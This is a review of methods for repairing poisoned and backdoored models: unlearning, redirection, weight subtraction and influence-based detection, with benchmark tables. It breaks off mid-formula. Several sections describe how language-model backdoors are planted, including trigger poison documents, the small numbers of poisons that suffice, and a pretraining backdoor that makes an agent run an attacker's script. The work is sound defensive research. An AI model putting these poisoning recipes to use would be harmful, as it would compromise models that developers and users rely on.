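Schoepf and colleagues ran Potion on wrong labels, and it badly damaged the model. In their benchmark of three corruptions, average clean accuracy on a full-size ResNet-9 fell from 90.87% to 55.78%. Random mislabels probably affect weights throughout the network, so Potion has to shrink many weights before the mislabels stop having an effect. In another version of the benchmark, though, Potion kept clean accuracy at 85.84%.

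Their own method, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), accepts that the model will learn from the missed poisons during the repair. It tries to control where in the network this happens. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. Remove the flagged examples' false labels from the original neurons, using only the flagged set. This leaves the original part less accurate on ordinary pictures.
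3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the flagged examples. Clean pictures repair the original neurons, while the flagged examples teach the new neurons the corruption.
4. Delete the new neurons.

For the second step, Schoepf and colleagues use negative preference optimization (NPO), a restrained form of gradient ascent. Let L be the loss on the flagged examples and L₀ their loss before the repair. With their setting, NPO in effect increases log(1 + L/L₀) instead of L itself. Once the loss reaches nine times L₀, each step pushes it up only a fifth as hard as at the start. The second step ends when the model gives the false label on fewer than 20% of the flagged examples, but the developer keeps applying NPO to the original neurons during the third step so that the corruption doesn't return.

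Every example passes through all the original neurons but only a fixed selection of the new ones, called its mask. Ordinary training examples get random masks, whereas all flagged examples share the same mask. Because the flagged examples always use the same new neurons, training redirects the corruption into them.

A missed poison has a random mask, so it can use only part of this channel. In the main experiments, each mask contains 20% of the new neurons. With 1,000 new neurons, a missed poison uses 200, about 40 of which are also in the flagged examples' mask. When those 40 already produce the false label, the original neurons are less likely to relearn it. Schoepf and colleagues tested an idealised version in which the developer knows every corrupted example when assigning masks. This version did somewhat better, so the imperfect overlap limits REM's performance.

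A patch test at r = 0.5 checked whether the corruption had moved into the new neurons. Before the repair, the original part of the network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned pictures. After five passes, it did so for about 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. With the new neurons switched on, the network still gave the attacker's label.

The table shows averages over the three corruptions and ten discovery rates on CIFAR-10. "Healed" means accuracy on the corrupted training images, measured against their true labels.

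| Method | Healed, half-size network | Clean accuracy, half-size | Healed, full-size network | Clean accuracy, full-size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.33% | 89.94% | 15.24% | 90.87% |
| Retraining | 53.61% | 90.46% | 44.13% | 91.46% |
| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% | 46.79% | 55.78% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98% | 86.97% | 51.98% | 85.85% |
| NPO alone | 64.84% | 87.59% | 54.54% | 87.66% |
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 65.35% | 91.33% |

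REM healed the most on both networks without reducing clean accuracy. With the same settings throughout, it was also the only method that performed well across the whole range of discovery rates and levels of regularity. With random mislabels and r = 0.5, for example, it healed between 75% and 77% in three runs. Every other method failed on some part of the range. Gradient ascent did well on average but poorly on less regular corruptions.

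Schoepf and colleagues emphasise the 81% figure, but the 65% for the full-size network is more relevant to a developer who has already trained a large model. REM's advantage over simpler methods varies. On a vision transformer trained on pictures of house numbers, REM healed 84.67% and gradient ascent healed 80.28%, and REM kept clean accuracy about three points higher.

Most of the gain over NPO alone comes from repairing the model while continuing to suppress the flagged labels, and redirection accounts for the rest. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, while still applying NPO to the original neurons, average healing on the half-size network fell from 81.16% to 77.31%.

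A developer who plans ahead can combine REM with example-tied dropout, a training method that gives each example its own small set of neurons for memorising details and switches these off after training. Dropout alone catches many random mislabels before anyone has flagged them, but it misses triggers because the network learns them in the neurons that all examples share. The combination healed 83.26% on the half-size network but lowered clean accuracy to 88.05%.

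REM took 10.7% as long as the original training, compared with 9.1% for Potion and 14.0% for Scrub. REM also needs access to the full training set and extra memory for the neurons it adds.

### Following the connections in a graph

Some data includes links between examples, which can help a developer find the effects of unflagged poisons. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Cognac, a repair method for graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers connected by citations. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so a manipulated node can distort the classification of nodes around it.

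The developer alternates between two procedures. The first deals with the neighbours:

1. Invert the features of the flagged nodes and see which other nodes' outputs change the most. In a network with two layers, only nodes within two links of a flagged node can change.
2. Move the internal representations of these affected nodes away from the flagged nodes and towards their other neighbours.

Let z_v be the representation of an affected node, z_p that of one of its other neighbours and z_n that of a flagged node. The loss for the second step is

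−log σ(z_v · z_p) − log σ(−z_v · z_n),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as z_v becomes more similar to z_p and less similar to z_n.

The second procedure alternates gradient ascent on the flagged labels with ordinary training on the remaining nodes. Each step has its own optimizer and learning rate, and ascent usually works best with the lower rate. This limits the damage from ascent, while the ascent counteracts what the model relearns from missed manipulations.

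Kolipaka and colleagues tested Cognac on ten datasets with two attacks, one that swapped labels between two classes and one that added false links between them. With only 5% of the manipulated nodes or links flagged, Cognac recovered most of the accuracy of a model trained on fully corrected data. It consistently did better than retraining without the flagged items and was about eight times faster. On a citation network with 169,343 nodes, it beat retraining by more than ten points in accuracy on the affected classes.

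They also ran each procedure separately. The table shows accuracy on the two attacked classes in a network of computer scientists linked by joint papers and in Cora, a small citation network.

| Method | Computer scientists | Cora |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Moving neighbours only | 47.2% | 42.1% |
| Ascent and training only | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| Cognac | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Training on corrected data | 90.1% | 71.1% |

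Both steps are necessary, since moving the neighbours achieves little without correcting the labels. In these runs, Cognac lowered accuracy on the other classes by 7.5 points for the computer scientists and 4 points for Cora. In the main experiments, the loss averaged over discovery rates was at most 1.4 points for the computer scientists and up to 4.5 for Cora.

The label swap is the same kind of interclass confusion that SSD failed on. Cognac has an advantage there because it can use the graph's links, which an ordinary image dataset lacks, to correct nodes that nobody has flagged. It relies on connected nodes usually belonging to the same class, which Kolipaka and colleagues acknowledge is not true of every graph.

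### Repairs that don't start from the flagged examples

A developer may have deleted the flagged examples already, or may no longer have any of the training data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, introduced earlier, describes a method called RELOAD for the first situation. The developer saves the gradient of the total training loss at the end of training. Subtracting the retain set's gradient from it gives the flagged set's gradient:

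g_F = g_S − g_R.

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent along g_F. Then, for each weight, it adds a small constant to the sizes of g_F and g_S and divides the first by the second. It resets the weights with the lowest ratios to random values. Finally, it trains the model on the retain set until the loss stops falling.

RELOAD resets weights with low ratios, whereas SSD shrinks those with high ones. RELOAD's rationale is that a small gradient means a weight already fits the flagged examples well. The two ratios differ slightly because RELOAD sums the gradients first, so opposite signs can cancel, while SSD squares each gradient before averaging. Even so, at least one method's account of where a network stores poisons is probably incomplete.

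*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* reports that, with 100 poisons in CIFAR-10, RELOAD reaches high corrected accuracy at every discovery rate from 0.1 upwards. But at a rate of 0.1, RELOAD's last stage trains on the 90 missed poisons, and Goel and colleagues found that retraining fails at the same poison dose. RELOAD also resets some weights, but that doesn't obviously explain why the backdoor doesn't return. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD against the poisons but needed much more computation. This is also unexpected, because Bad Teacher performed badly in Goel and colleagues' benchmark. Both results need replication before a developer relies on them.

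If the training data is gone altogether, the developer can create new corrupted examples. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a method called CUTS that deliberately makes the model worse first. For a patch backdoor, the developer puts the patch on some other pictures, gives them the attacker's label and briefly trains the model on them. The difference between the new parameters and the old ones shows the direction in which the corruption moves the model. The developer then goes the opposite way:

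repaired parameters = θ − a × (θ_worse − θ),

where θ is the poisoned model, θ_worse is the same model after the extra training and a is the strength of the correction. For triggers, the developer chooses the smallest a that brings attack success on the new examples down to 1% or less.

The same procedure works for wrong labels. Training the model on randomly labelled pictures makes it guess almost at random, so CUTS moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Mozafari and colleagues report that this regains a large fraction of the accuracy lost to label noise, and that CUTS nearly eliminates backdoors with little damage. The method assumes that the effects of clean and corrupted data on the parameters add up, which is only approximately true. The developer must also know what kind of corruption to imitate, including what the trigger looks like.

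Another method, Scaled Activation Projection (SAP), starts from examples on which the model has a low loss, which the developer presumes are correctly labelled. Mozafari and colleagues describe it as the leading specialised method for label noise. SAP uses the network's internal activations on these examples to find the directions that matter for clean data, then adjusts the weights to reduce the model's response in other directions. Selecting examples by low loss makes sense for scattered labelling errors, which tend to be hard to fit. It is riskier for backdoors, because a model that has learned a trigger also has a low loss on the poisons, so some of them could be selected as clean.

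Research on wrong labels does not always distinguish cases where only some of the bad examples have been found from ordinary unlearning. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), which compares methods for correcting noisy labels, uses an automatic filter to flag examples. It treats a model retrained on all the other data as the ideal, a target that suits random errors better than triggers.

### When a few examples are not enough

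SSD, Potion, REM and Cognac all need flagged examples that represent the rest of the poisons. In tests with the moving patch, Potion removed nearly all of the poison's effect when the flagged set included at least 10% of the poisons, which showed the patch in various corners. With one flagged picture, which shows the patch in only one corner, Schoepf and Foster saw no unlearning. An attacker could make removal harder by planting two unrelated triggers. A developer who had found examples of only one would have no information about which weights respond to the other.

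SSD and Potion also assume that the corruption is concentrated in relatively few weights. This seems true of a small patch, less so of a sine wave, and not of swapped or random labels. REM depends less on this assumption because it moves the corruption instead of locating it. The attackers in all these experiments used fixed recipes and did not try to defeat the repair. Goel and colleagues call for tests against attackers who know which unlearning method the developer will use. Such an attacker might choose a trigger that overlaps with features the model needs for ordinary pictures, so that shrinking the responsible weights would also reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

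## How many poisons must be found, and which ones?

Retraining fails when too many poisons remain in the retain set, so what matters is how many the developer has missed. Suppose an attack works whenever the training data contains at least k poisons, and the attacker planted m. A developer who finds a fraction r of them leaves (1 − r)m behind. Retraining removes the backdoor only if fewer than k remain:

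(1 − r)m < k, or r > 1 − k/m.

With k = 100 and m = 500, the developer must find more than 80% of the poisons. If the attacker planted 1,000, the developer must find more than 90%. In both cases the developer can miss at most 99, so the developer must find one more poison for each extra one the attacker plants.

The 80% figure matches the patch experiment, in which retraining had no effect until about that point. But k may have been below 100 there. Goel and colleagues saw the same trends when they planted only 100 poisons, which suggests that the backdoor could survive with fewer. Developers rarely know k, and it isn't a sharp threshold, because attack success rises over a range of poison counts and varies between training runs.

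### What a random inspection finds

A developer who inspects a random fraction of the training data finds, on average, the same fraction of the poisons. In the opening example, the expected number is 100, and the developer would usually find between 82 and 118. The developer would have to inspect about 40,000 pictures to reach r = 0.8.

The inspection gives an estimate of m. If a randomly chosen fifth of the data contains 100 poisons, the whole dataset probably contains about 500, so about 400 are still undetected. We can't tell from a random inspection whether 400 are enough to sustain the attack.

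### How many poisons a language model needs

The most direct measurements of k come from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisons through this text. Each poison was a document containing some ordinary prose, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, which trained the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

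The attack failed with 100 poisons and worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference. So for this attack, k is between 100 and 250, and the poisoned share of the data is a poor predictor of whether the attack will work.

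The leftover formula turns these results into discovery rates, assuming that the missed poisons are as effective as a random selection.

| Poisons planted | Not enough (leaves 250) | Enough (leaves 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | r = 0% | r = 60% |
| 500 | r = 50% | r = 80% |
| 1,000 | r = 75% | r = 90% |
| 5,000 | r = 95% | r = 98% |

Random inspection is impractical at this scale. A random 1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text is 2.6 billion tokens, and reading all of it would uncover only two or three of 250 poisons.

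Attackers may also be able to plant many more poisons than they need. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that a comment posted on a web page ends up in a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker needs to target about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Targeting a million pages would plant about 1,300 documents, and the developer would then have to find between 81% and 92% of them.

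### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues found similar behaviour in fine-tuning, where fewer poisons were enough. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisons to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and fitted a curve to the results. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, the curve gives a success rate of 11% with 10 poisons, 55% with 20 and 78% with 30, so the attack has no single threshold. These curves are only rough guides, since the one for GPT-3.5-turbo reaches 80% at 32 to 37 poisons, well below what the actual runs needed.

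The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected the number of poisons needed more than the amount of clean data did. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In tests on Pythia, an open language model, the attack also needed more poisons when many of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data for the attack to work.

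This suggests a repair they did not test: retraining at a lower learning rate. If the attacker planted 100 poisons, raising k from 20 to 90 would reduce the required r from 80% to 10%. However, the model would also learn everything else more slowly, and the developer would not know how much k had changed.

Later work supports the finding that extra clean data gives little protection. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies poisons that make a fine-tuned model leak its training examples. A hundred poisons were about as effective among 10,000 examples as among 2,500. In one test, the rate of near-verbatim leaks was 8.84% with 50 poisons and 8.44% with 100, so finding and removing half of the 100 would not have reduced the leaks.

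More complicated behaviour seems to take more poisons. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus with a backdoor that makes the model download and run an attacker's script. They then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer's command line. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. With their more effective trigger and poison design, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion.

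All three models had the same amount of training text, so k can fall as models grow. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison rate to 0.0005%, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. That is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that taught every model the behaviour in the gibberish experiment. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour and shouldn't reassure or alarm a developer who faces a different one.

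Clean data can strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Fine-tuning the original model on these lists did not make it answer in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. They argue that the model cannot separate the name from the task using the poisons alone, and that the clean lists make this possible by showing the same task with other names.

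A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The number of poisons still mattered in these experiments. In Clarke and colleagues' test of teaching a model to write like someone from the 19th century, the model did so in 77.3% of answers after training on 600 poisons and in 7.7% after training on 100, with the same total number of examples.

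### Some poisons matter more than others

Poisons are not always interchangeable, although the leftover count treats them as if they were. Li and colleagues start from one test picture that the poisoned model gets wrong and calculate how strongly each training picture influences that mistake. They then change the test picture by giving it a random label, blurring it, rotating it or recolouring it, and calculate the influences again. They flag training pictures whose influence drops sharply under nearly all of these changes.

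The tests used ResNet-18 with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100 (350 for the patch, which needed more). Retraining without the flagged set brought attack success below 5% in all six tests, compared with three for the next-best detectors. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Attack | Dataset | r | Precision | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 13.3% | about 3,760 |
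| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 17.6% | about 2,820 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 3.3% | about 2,940 |
| Frequency trigger | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 2.9% | about 4,310 |
| Patch | CIFAR-100 | 96.9% | 37.3% | about 910 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100 | 62.4% | 2.1% | about 3,710 |

Li and colleagues compared detectors and concluded that the frequency trigger keeps working unless the developer removes nearly all of its poisons. The patch trigger was easier to remove, and its attack success fell as detectors found more of the poisons. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of r, because each detector also deleted a different set of clean pictures.

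Witches' Brew, the attack on a single test picture, behaved quite differently. On CIFAR-10, deleting the flagged 19.4% of poisons (about 97) and retraining reduced attack success to zero, even though about 403 poisons remained. When Li and colleagues instead deleted those 403 and kept the flagged 97, attack success stayed at 100%. They infer that only a few Witches' Brew poisons make the attack succeed, and that their method finds those few. On CIFAR-100, deleting the flagged 62.4% also worked and deleting the other 37.6% did not, but that could be simply because the flagged set contained more of the poisons.

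The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the 97 poisons, because the flagged set also contained about 2,840 clean pictures, whereas the other set contained none. The method chose those clean pictures for their influence on the same mistake, so deleting them may have helped to correct it. A fairer test would delete only the 97 poisons. There were also only three runs, each with one target picture. The experiment is good evidence that finding 80% of the poisons can be useless, and weaker evidence that finding 19% can be enough.

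### The price of false alarms

If a detector finds a fraction r of m poisons with precision p, the number of flagged pictures is

r × m / p.

For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, this is 500 / 0.133, or about 3,760 pictures, of which 3,260 are clean. Retraining without all 3,760 removes 7.5% of the dataset. The selection is still far better than chance, since 3,760 random pictures would contain about 38 poisons.

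Someone could look through the flagged pictures and put the clean ones back. This should work for both trigger attacks because the poisons have visibly wrong labels. It would not work for Witches' Brew, whose poisons have correct labels and almost invisible changes.

Li and colleagues could miss fewer poisons but raise more false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how they altered the test picture. When they changed only its label, they still found every frequency poison on CIFAR-10 but flagged about 7,900 pictures. They flagged about 460 when they changed only the image, but found 26.4% of the poisons.

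Their tests on Imagenette, which has only about 9,500 training pictures, show how false alarms affect accuracy. The patch was on 858 of those pictures. EK-FAC is the ordinary influence estimate that their method builds on. Retraining reduced attack success to 1.6% or less in every row. The clean-picture counts are calculated from the reported precision and r.

| Detector | Misclassified test pictures used | Clean pictures deleted | Test accuracy |
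|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 1 | about 3,000 | 68.7% |
| EK-FAC | 10 | about 2,340 | 75.8% |
| EK-FAC, keeping only pictures flagged repeatedly | 10 | about 870 | 77.8% |
| Δ-Influence | 1 | about 890 | 79.7% |
| Δ-Influence | 5 | about 430 | 80.0% |

Deleting 3,000 clean pictures, nearly a third of the dataset, lowered accuracy by about 11 points compared with deleting 430. Below 900, the number deleted hardly affected accuracy. For the frequency trigger, Li and colleagues raised precision from 25.8% to 28.7% by using ten test pictures instead of one, but accuracy fell from 75.4% to 75.0%. A developer who retrains can therefore tolerate a fair number of false alarms, at least on datasets like these.

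### Five repair methods on an impure flagged set

Other repair methods are more sensitive to false alarms. Li and colleagues gave their flagged sets to five methods:

| Method | Attack removed? | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Kept |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Kept, and higher than retraining on Imagenette |
| Scrub | Yes | Fell |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | Yes | Fell |
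| Bad Teacher | No | – |

At a precision of 13.3%, Scrub mostly pushes the model away from correct answers, which makes the model worse. With flagged sets from three less precise detectors, Scrub reduced the model to random guessing, which removes the attack only because the model no longer works. It is less clear how much accuracy the model loses with the better flagged sets, since Li and colleagues describe the drop as significant in one comparison and minor in another.

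Clean pictures in the flagged set cause a different problem for SSD, because they lower the ratio it compares with its threshold. In the earlier example of a weight that responds only to poisons, the ratio was 100 because the flagged set contained only poisons. It falls to 13.3 at a precision of 13.3%, and to 2.2 at 2.2%, the precision of the clustering detector described earlier. To make SSD shrink that weight, the developer has to lower the threshold, and SSD then also shrinks weights that ordinary pictures need.

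### Why did fine-tuning work here?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10 data that still contained about 403 of 500 Witches' Brew poisons, and the attack stopped working. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the same network and dataset and deleted all 750 of their poisons first, but found that fine-tuning did little or nothing against the attack. Li and colleagues therefore cannot have succeeded because they knew more of the poisons.

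Training length can't explain it either. Li and colleagues used the code and training settings of Goel and colleagues, who fine-tuned all layers for 1,000 steps of 512 pictures, or about ten passes over the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues also allowed up to ten passes and updated all layers in their main version.

A more likely cause is the learning rate. Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.001. Goel and colleagues reused the rate from the original training, which must have been above 0.0025 because they say they reduced the rate to that value to keep Scrub stable. A higher learning rate moves the parameters further in the same number of passes and makes weight decay shrink unused weights faster. This would fit the theory that poisons shift a model too far for brief fine-tuning at a low rate to undo.

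The clean pictures in the flagged set are another possible cause. Pawelczyk and colleagues deleted only poisons, whereas Li and colleagues also deleted about 2,840 clean pictures that their method linked to the mistake.

Chance may also have played a part, since there were only three runs with one target each, compared with roughly 30 usable targets in the other study. Even if fine-tuning failed on half of all targets, it would succeed on all three one time in eight.

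Testing both learning rates on both kinds of flagged set would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does this, a developer whose fine-tuning has failed at a low learning rate should try the original rate before retraining from scratch. In Goel and colleagues' setup, fine-tuning at the original rate takes a quarter as many steps as retraining from scratch.

### Finding the remaining poisons from a few known ones

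A developer who has found too few poisons could train a classifier to search for the rest, though Goel and colleagues doubt that this works for small flagged sets and well-hidden triggers.

A standard result in learning theory shows how many pictures such a search needs. Suppose the developer has inspected n random pictures, considers H possible rules, and picks one that sorts all n pictures correctly. If one of the H rules is the true one, then

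n ≥ ( ln H + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all pictures. Because poisons are rare, ε has to be very small. In the opening example, a rule that calls every picture clean is wrong only 1% of the time.

If the developer knows what a 3×3 patch looks like, they only have to learn which of 900 possible positions it occupies in a CIFAR-10 picture. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 9,800 inspected pictures, and the developer in the example has inspected 10,000. The rule should make at most about 40 mistakes on the other 40,000, so it would miss at most about 40 poisons. With k = 100, retraining would then work.

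If the rule can be any weighted sum of the picture's 3,072 numbers, there are infinitely many candidates. A measure of the rules' flexibility, which is 3,073 for this family, then replaces ln H. In the worst case, the number of pictures needed grows in proportion to 3,073/ε, which is on the order of three million, or 60 times the size of the dataset. Real triggers may not be the worst case, and poisons may be easier to separate using a trained network's internal features than using raw pixels. But attackers choose the trigger, and the frequency trigger was an attempt to make detection hard. SSD and Potion avoid this search.

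The guarantee also assumes that the inspected pictures are a random sample, which a detector's flagged set is not. Even a confirmed poison can be a poor starting point for finding the others. When Li and colleagues traced influence from a known Witches' Brew poison instead of the misclassified test picture, they found only 8.4% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100, the same approach found 84% of the poisons and removed the attack. They argue that poisons affect the target picture collectively and have much weaker links to one another.

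A small set of known examples can also leave out whole categories. *SAGE* (2026) cleans poisoned training data by comparing it with verified examples. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its classifier was 51.7% accurate with 22 verified examples and 73.5% with 200. Accuracy fell to 68.7% with 500, so covering the classes mattered more than the size of the set.

A small flagged set can also miss a trigger entirely. If 5% of the poisons carry a second trigger, a random flagged set of 20 poisons has a 36% chance of containing none with that trigger, compared with 0.6% for a set of 100. If the attacker planted 5,000 documents in a language model's training data, that 5% would be 250 documents, which was enough for a working backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

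## Can backdoors be unlearned from large language models?

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can remove the backdoor from a large language model with a short run of extra training. There is much less evidence that backdoors with unknown triggers can be removed, although two studies from 2026 report that removing something else can disable them too.

Retraining a large language model from scratch is often impractical. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) calls repeated pretraining computationally prohibitive, and one of its test models, OLMo-2-7B, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Retraining is more practical if the poisons entered during fine-tuning, because the developer can go back to the model from before that stage and repeat only the fine-tuning. If they entered during pretraining, the developer has to repeat all the training that came after them,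 including any later fine-tuning. There may also be no single bad source to remove, because attackers can plant text through comment sections on other people's websites, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes.

The output is also harder to judge, because a prompt has many acceptable continuations, while a picture of a dog with a trigger patch has one right label. Researchers usually measure attack success with a detector suited to the behaviour, such as a language identifier for unwanted German. As with image classifiers, a low attack success rate doesn't mean that the model now answers well.

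What the developer can do depends on what they know:

- With the poisoned examples, they can train the model away from those examples or subtract their estimated effect.
- With the trigger, they can write new examples in which normal text follows it.
- With neither, they have to hope that a repair aimed at something else also disables the backdoor.

Known poisons often reveal the trigger, but some poisons have no trigger at all.

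### When the poisoned examples are known

Having the poisoned examples doesn't guarantee that unlearning will remove a backdoor. None of the six methods tried on GPT-2's "Disney" backdoor removed it. Zhao and colleagues reduced attack success with RapidUn but didn't eliminate it.

Corrupted data can also overwrite facts the model used to know, so a full repair has to restore the true answer as well as remove the false one. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning methods bring the true answer back. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. They then continued pretraining Llama-3 8B on these passages and gave each unlearning method all the passages, but no documents with the correct facts.

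The methods were gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO, the restrained form of ascent that REM uses) and a "KL" method that moves the model's predictions on the false passages away from those of the corrupted model. Each method also trained on ordinary web text to limit the damage. The three right-hand columns cover only facts that the original model knew and the corrupted model got wrong.

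| Method | Accuracy on all facts | True answer restored | New wrong answer | False answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 45.7% | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |
| KL | 42.0% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| NPO | 63.4% | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| Never corrupted | 65.8% | – | – | – |

Gradient ascent removed the planted answer for 88% of these facts but restored the true answer for only 21%, and it damaged other facts that the corruption had not affected.

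NPO's result suggests that the false passages had suppressed the true facts without erasing them. Recovery may have been easier in this set-up, though, because both the corruption and the repair changed only LoRA adapters and left the original weights intact. Facts that the model had known well, such as a person's citizenship, usually came back, while causes of death and awards mostly did not.

The passages in this test mixed false facts with true statements about unrelated subjects. When Rezaei and colleagues ran the methods on passages containing only the false facts, the KL method's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 57.7% and gradient ascent's from 35.3% to 47.5%, while NPO's fell slightly, to 60.5%. A developer who uses the KL method or gradient ascent should therefore first cut flagged documents down to the harmful parts.

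All three methods failed against a messier corruption. Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people. For example, every "John" became "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method brought it above 32.4%.

An older copy of the model can help. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei and colleagues start from a checkpoint with parameters θ₀, saved before the corrupted data arrived. They fine-tune it on the flagged documents, which gives θ₁, and subtract the change from the final model θ:

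repaired parameters = θ − a × (θ₁ − θ₀),

where a sets the strength of the correction. CUTS, described earlier, makes a similar subtraction but measures the change on the poisoned model itself. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this gives a noisier estimate, because the poisoned model has already absorbed the documents. Their results on the same set of facts support them:

| Model | Never corrupted | Corrupted | Change measured on the corrupted model | Change measured on the last clean checkpoint |
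|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.80% | 44.31% | 44.50% | 63.95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49.76% | 37.60% | 38.47% | 47.80% |

The checkpoint doesn't have to be recent. OLMo regained two-thirds of the lost accuracy with one saved about 3.5 trillion tokens before the corruption. This is useful if the developer can't tell exactly when the first poison arrived. But these tests used false facts, not triggers, and the developer had all the corrupted documents.

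The two papers report different results for NPO. It recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy in the first paper's most heavily corrupted Llama model, but only a fifth in the second paper's Llama model, and it made OLMo worse. The papers used different versions of Llama, which may partly explain the difference. Developers would still need to test NPO on their own model before relying on it.

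Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) come closer to a real investigation in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* because they had to find the poisons first. They fine-tuned nine models to summarise documents and poisoned the training summaries by reversing their sentiment, adding toxic content, changing a fact or skewing how a group of people is portrayed. None of these poisons has a trigger. To find them, they used an influence estimate to pick out the most influential fifth of the training examples, then narrowed these down with automatic checks of the text. With 10% of the data poisoned, they found 84% to 94% of the poisons, depending on the model and attack.

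They then ran gradient ascent on the flagged set, stopping early if the quality of clean summaries dropped. Ascent repaired 85.3% of the poisoned behaviour on average, whereas deleting the flagged examples and retraining repaired 100%. On these models, ascent took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. Ascent saves more time on bigger models, where Thota and Nilizadeh put it at about eight minutes and retraining at several hours.

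Retraining worked here even though roughly a tenth of the poisons remained in the data, probably because there was no trigger. Each clean summary trains the model to treat an ordinary document correctly, so the clean data contradicts the missed poisons, much as correctly labelled images of cats contradict mislabelled ones.

Poisoning also made the models copy more sentences from the source instead of paraphrasing, a side effect that a narrow test would miss. Gradient ascent largely reversed this too.

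In another test, the attacker spread the poisons across high, medium and low influence levels to make them harder to find. The discovery rate fell from 90% to 74%, but the repair rate barely changed, from 90.5% to 89.2%. This is encouraging, but the paper's figures aren't fully consistent. Elsewhere it gives repair rates of 85.3% for what looks like the same standard test and 78% to 82% for such evasive attacks.

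### When the trigger is known

A developer who knows the trigger can insert it into clean text and train the model to continue as if it weren't there. This directly contradicts the attacker's rule, which deleting poisons never does. The fraction of poisons the developer has found then matters much less, because the new examples work against every poison that uses the trigger.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) bases its method on this idea because gradient ascent can move a backdoor to a new label instead of removing it. Suppose a news classifier is given a sports story with a trigger and assigns a probability of 0.90 to "business" (the attacker's label), 0.07 to "world", 0.02 to "sports" and 0.01 to "science". A step of gradient ascent lowers the score for "business" and raises each of the other scores in proportion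 to that label's current probability. The score for "world" therefore rises more than the score for "sports", the correct label, and "world" may become the trigger's new label.

Their method, TICU, compares each clean text with a copy that contains the trigger. Let p and q be the model's class probabilities without and with the trigger, h and h′ its internal representations of the two texts, and θ₀ the poisoned parameters. D is the same measure of distance between probabilities as in Scrub. TICU minimises

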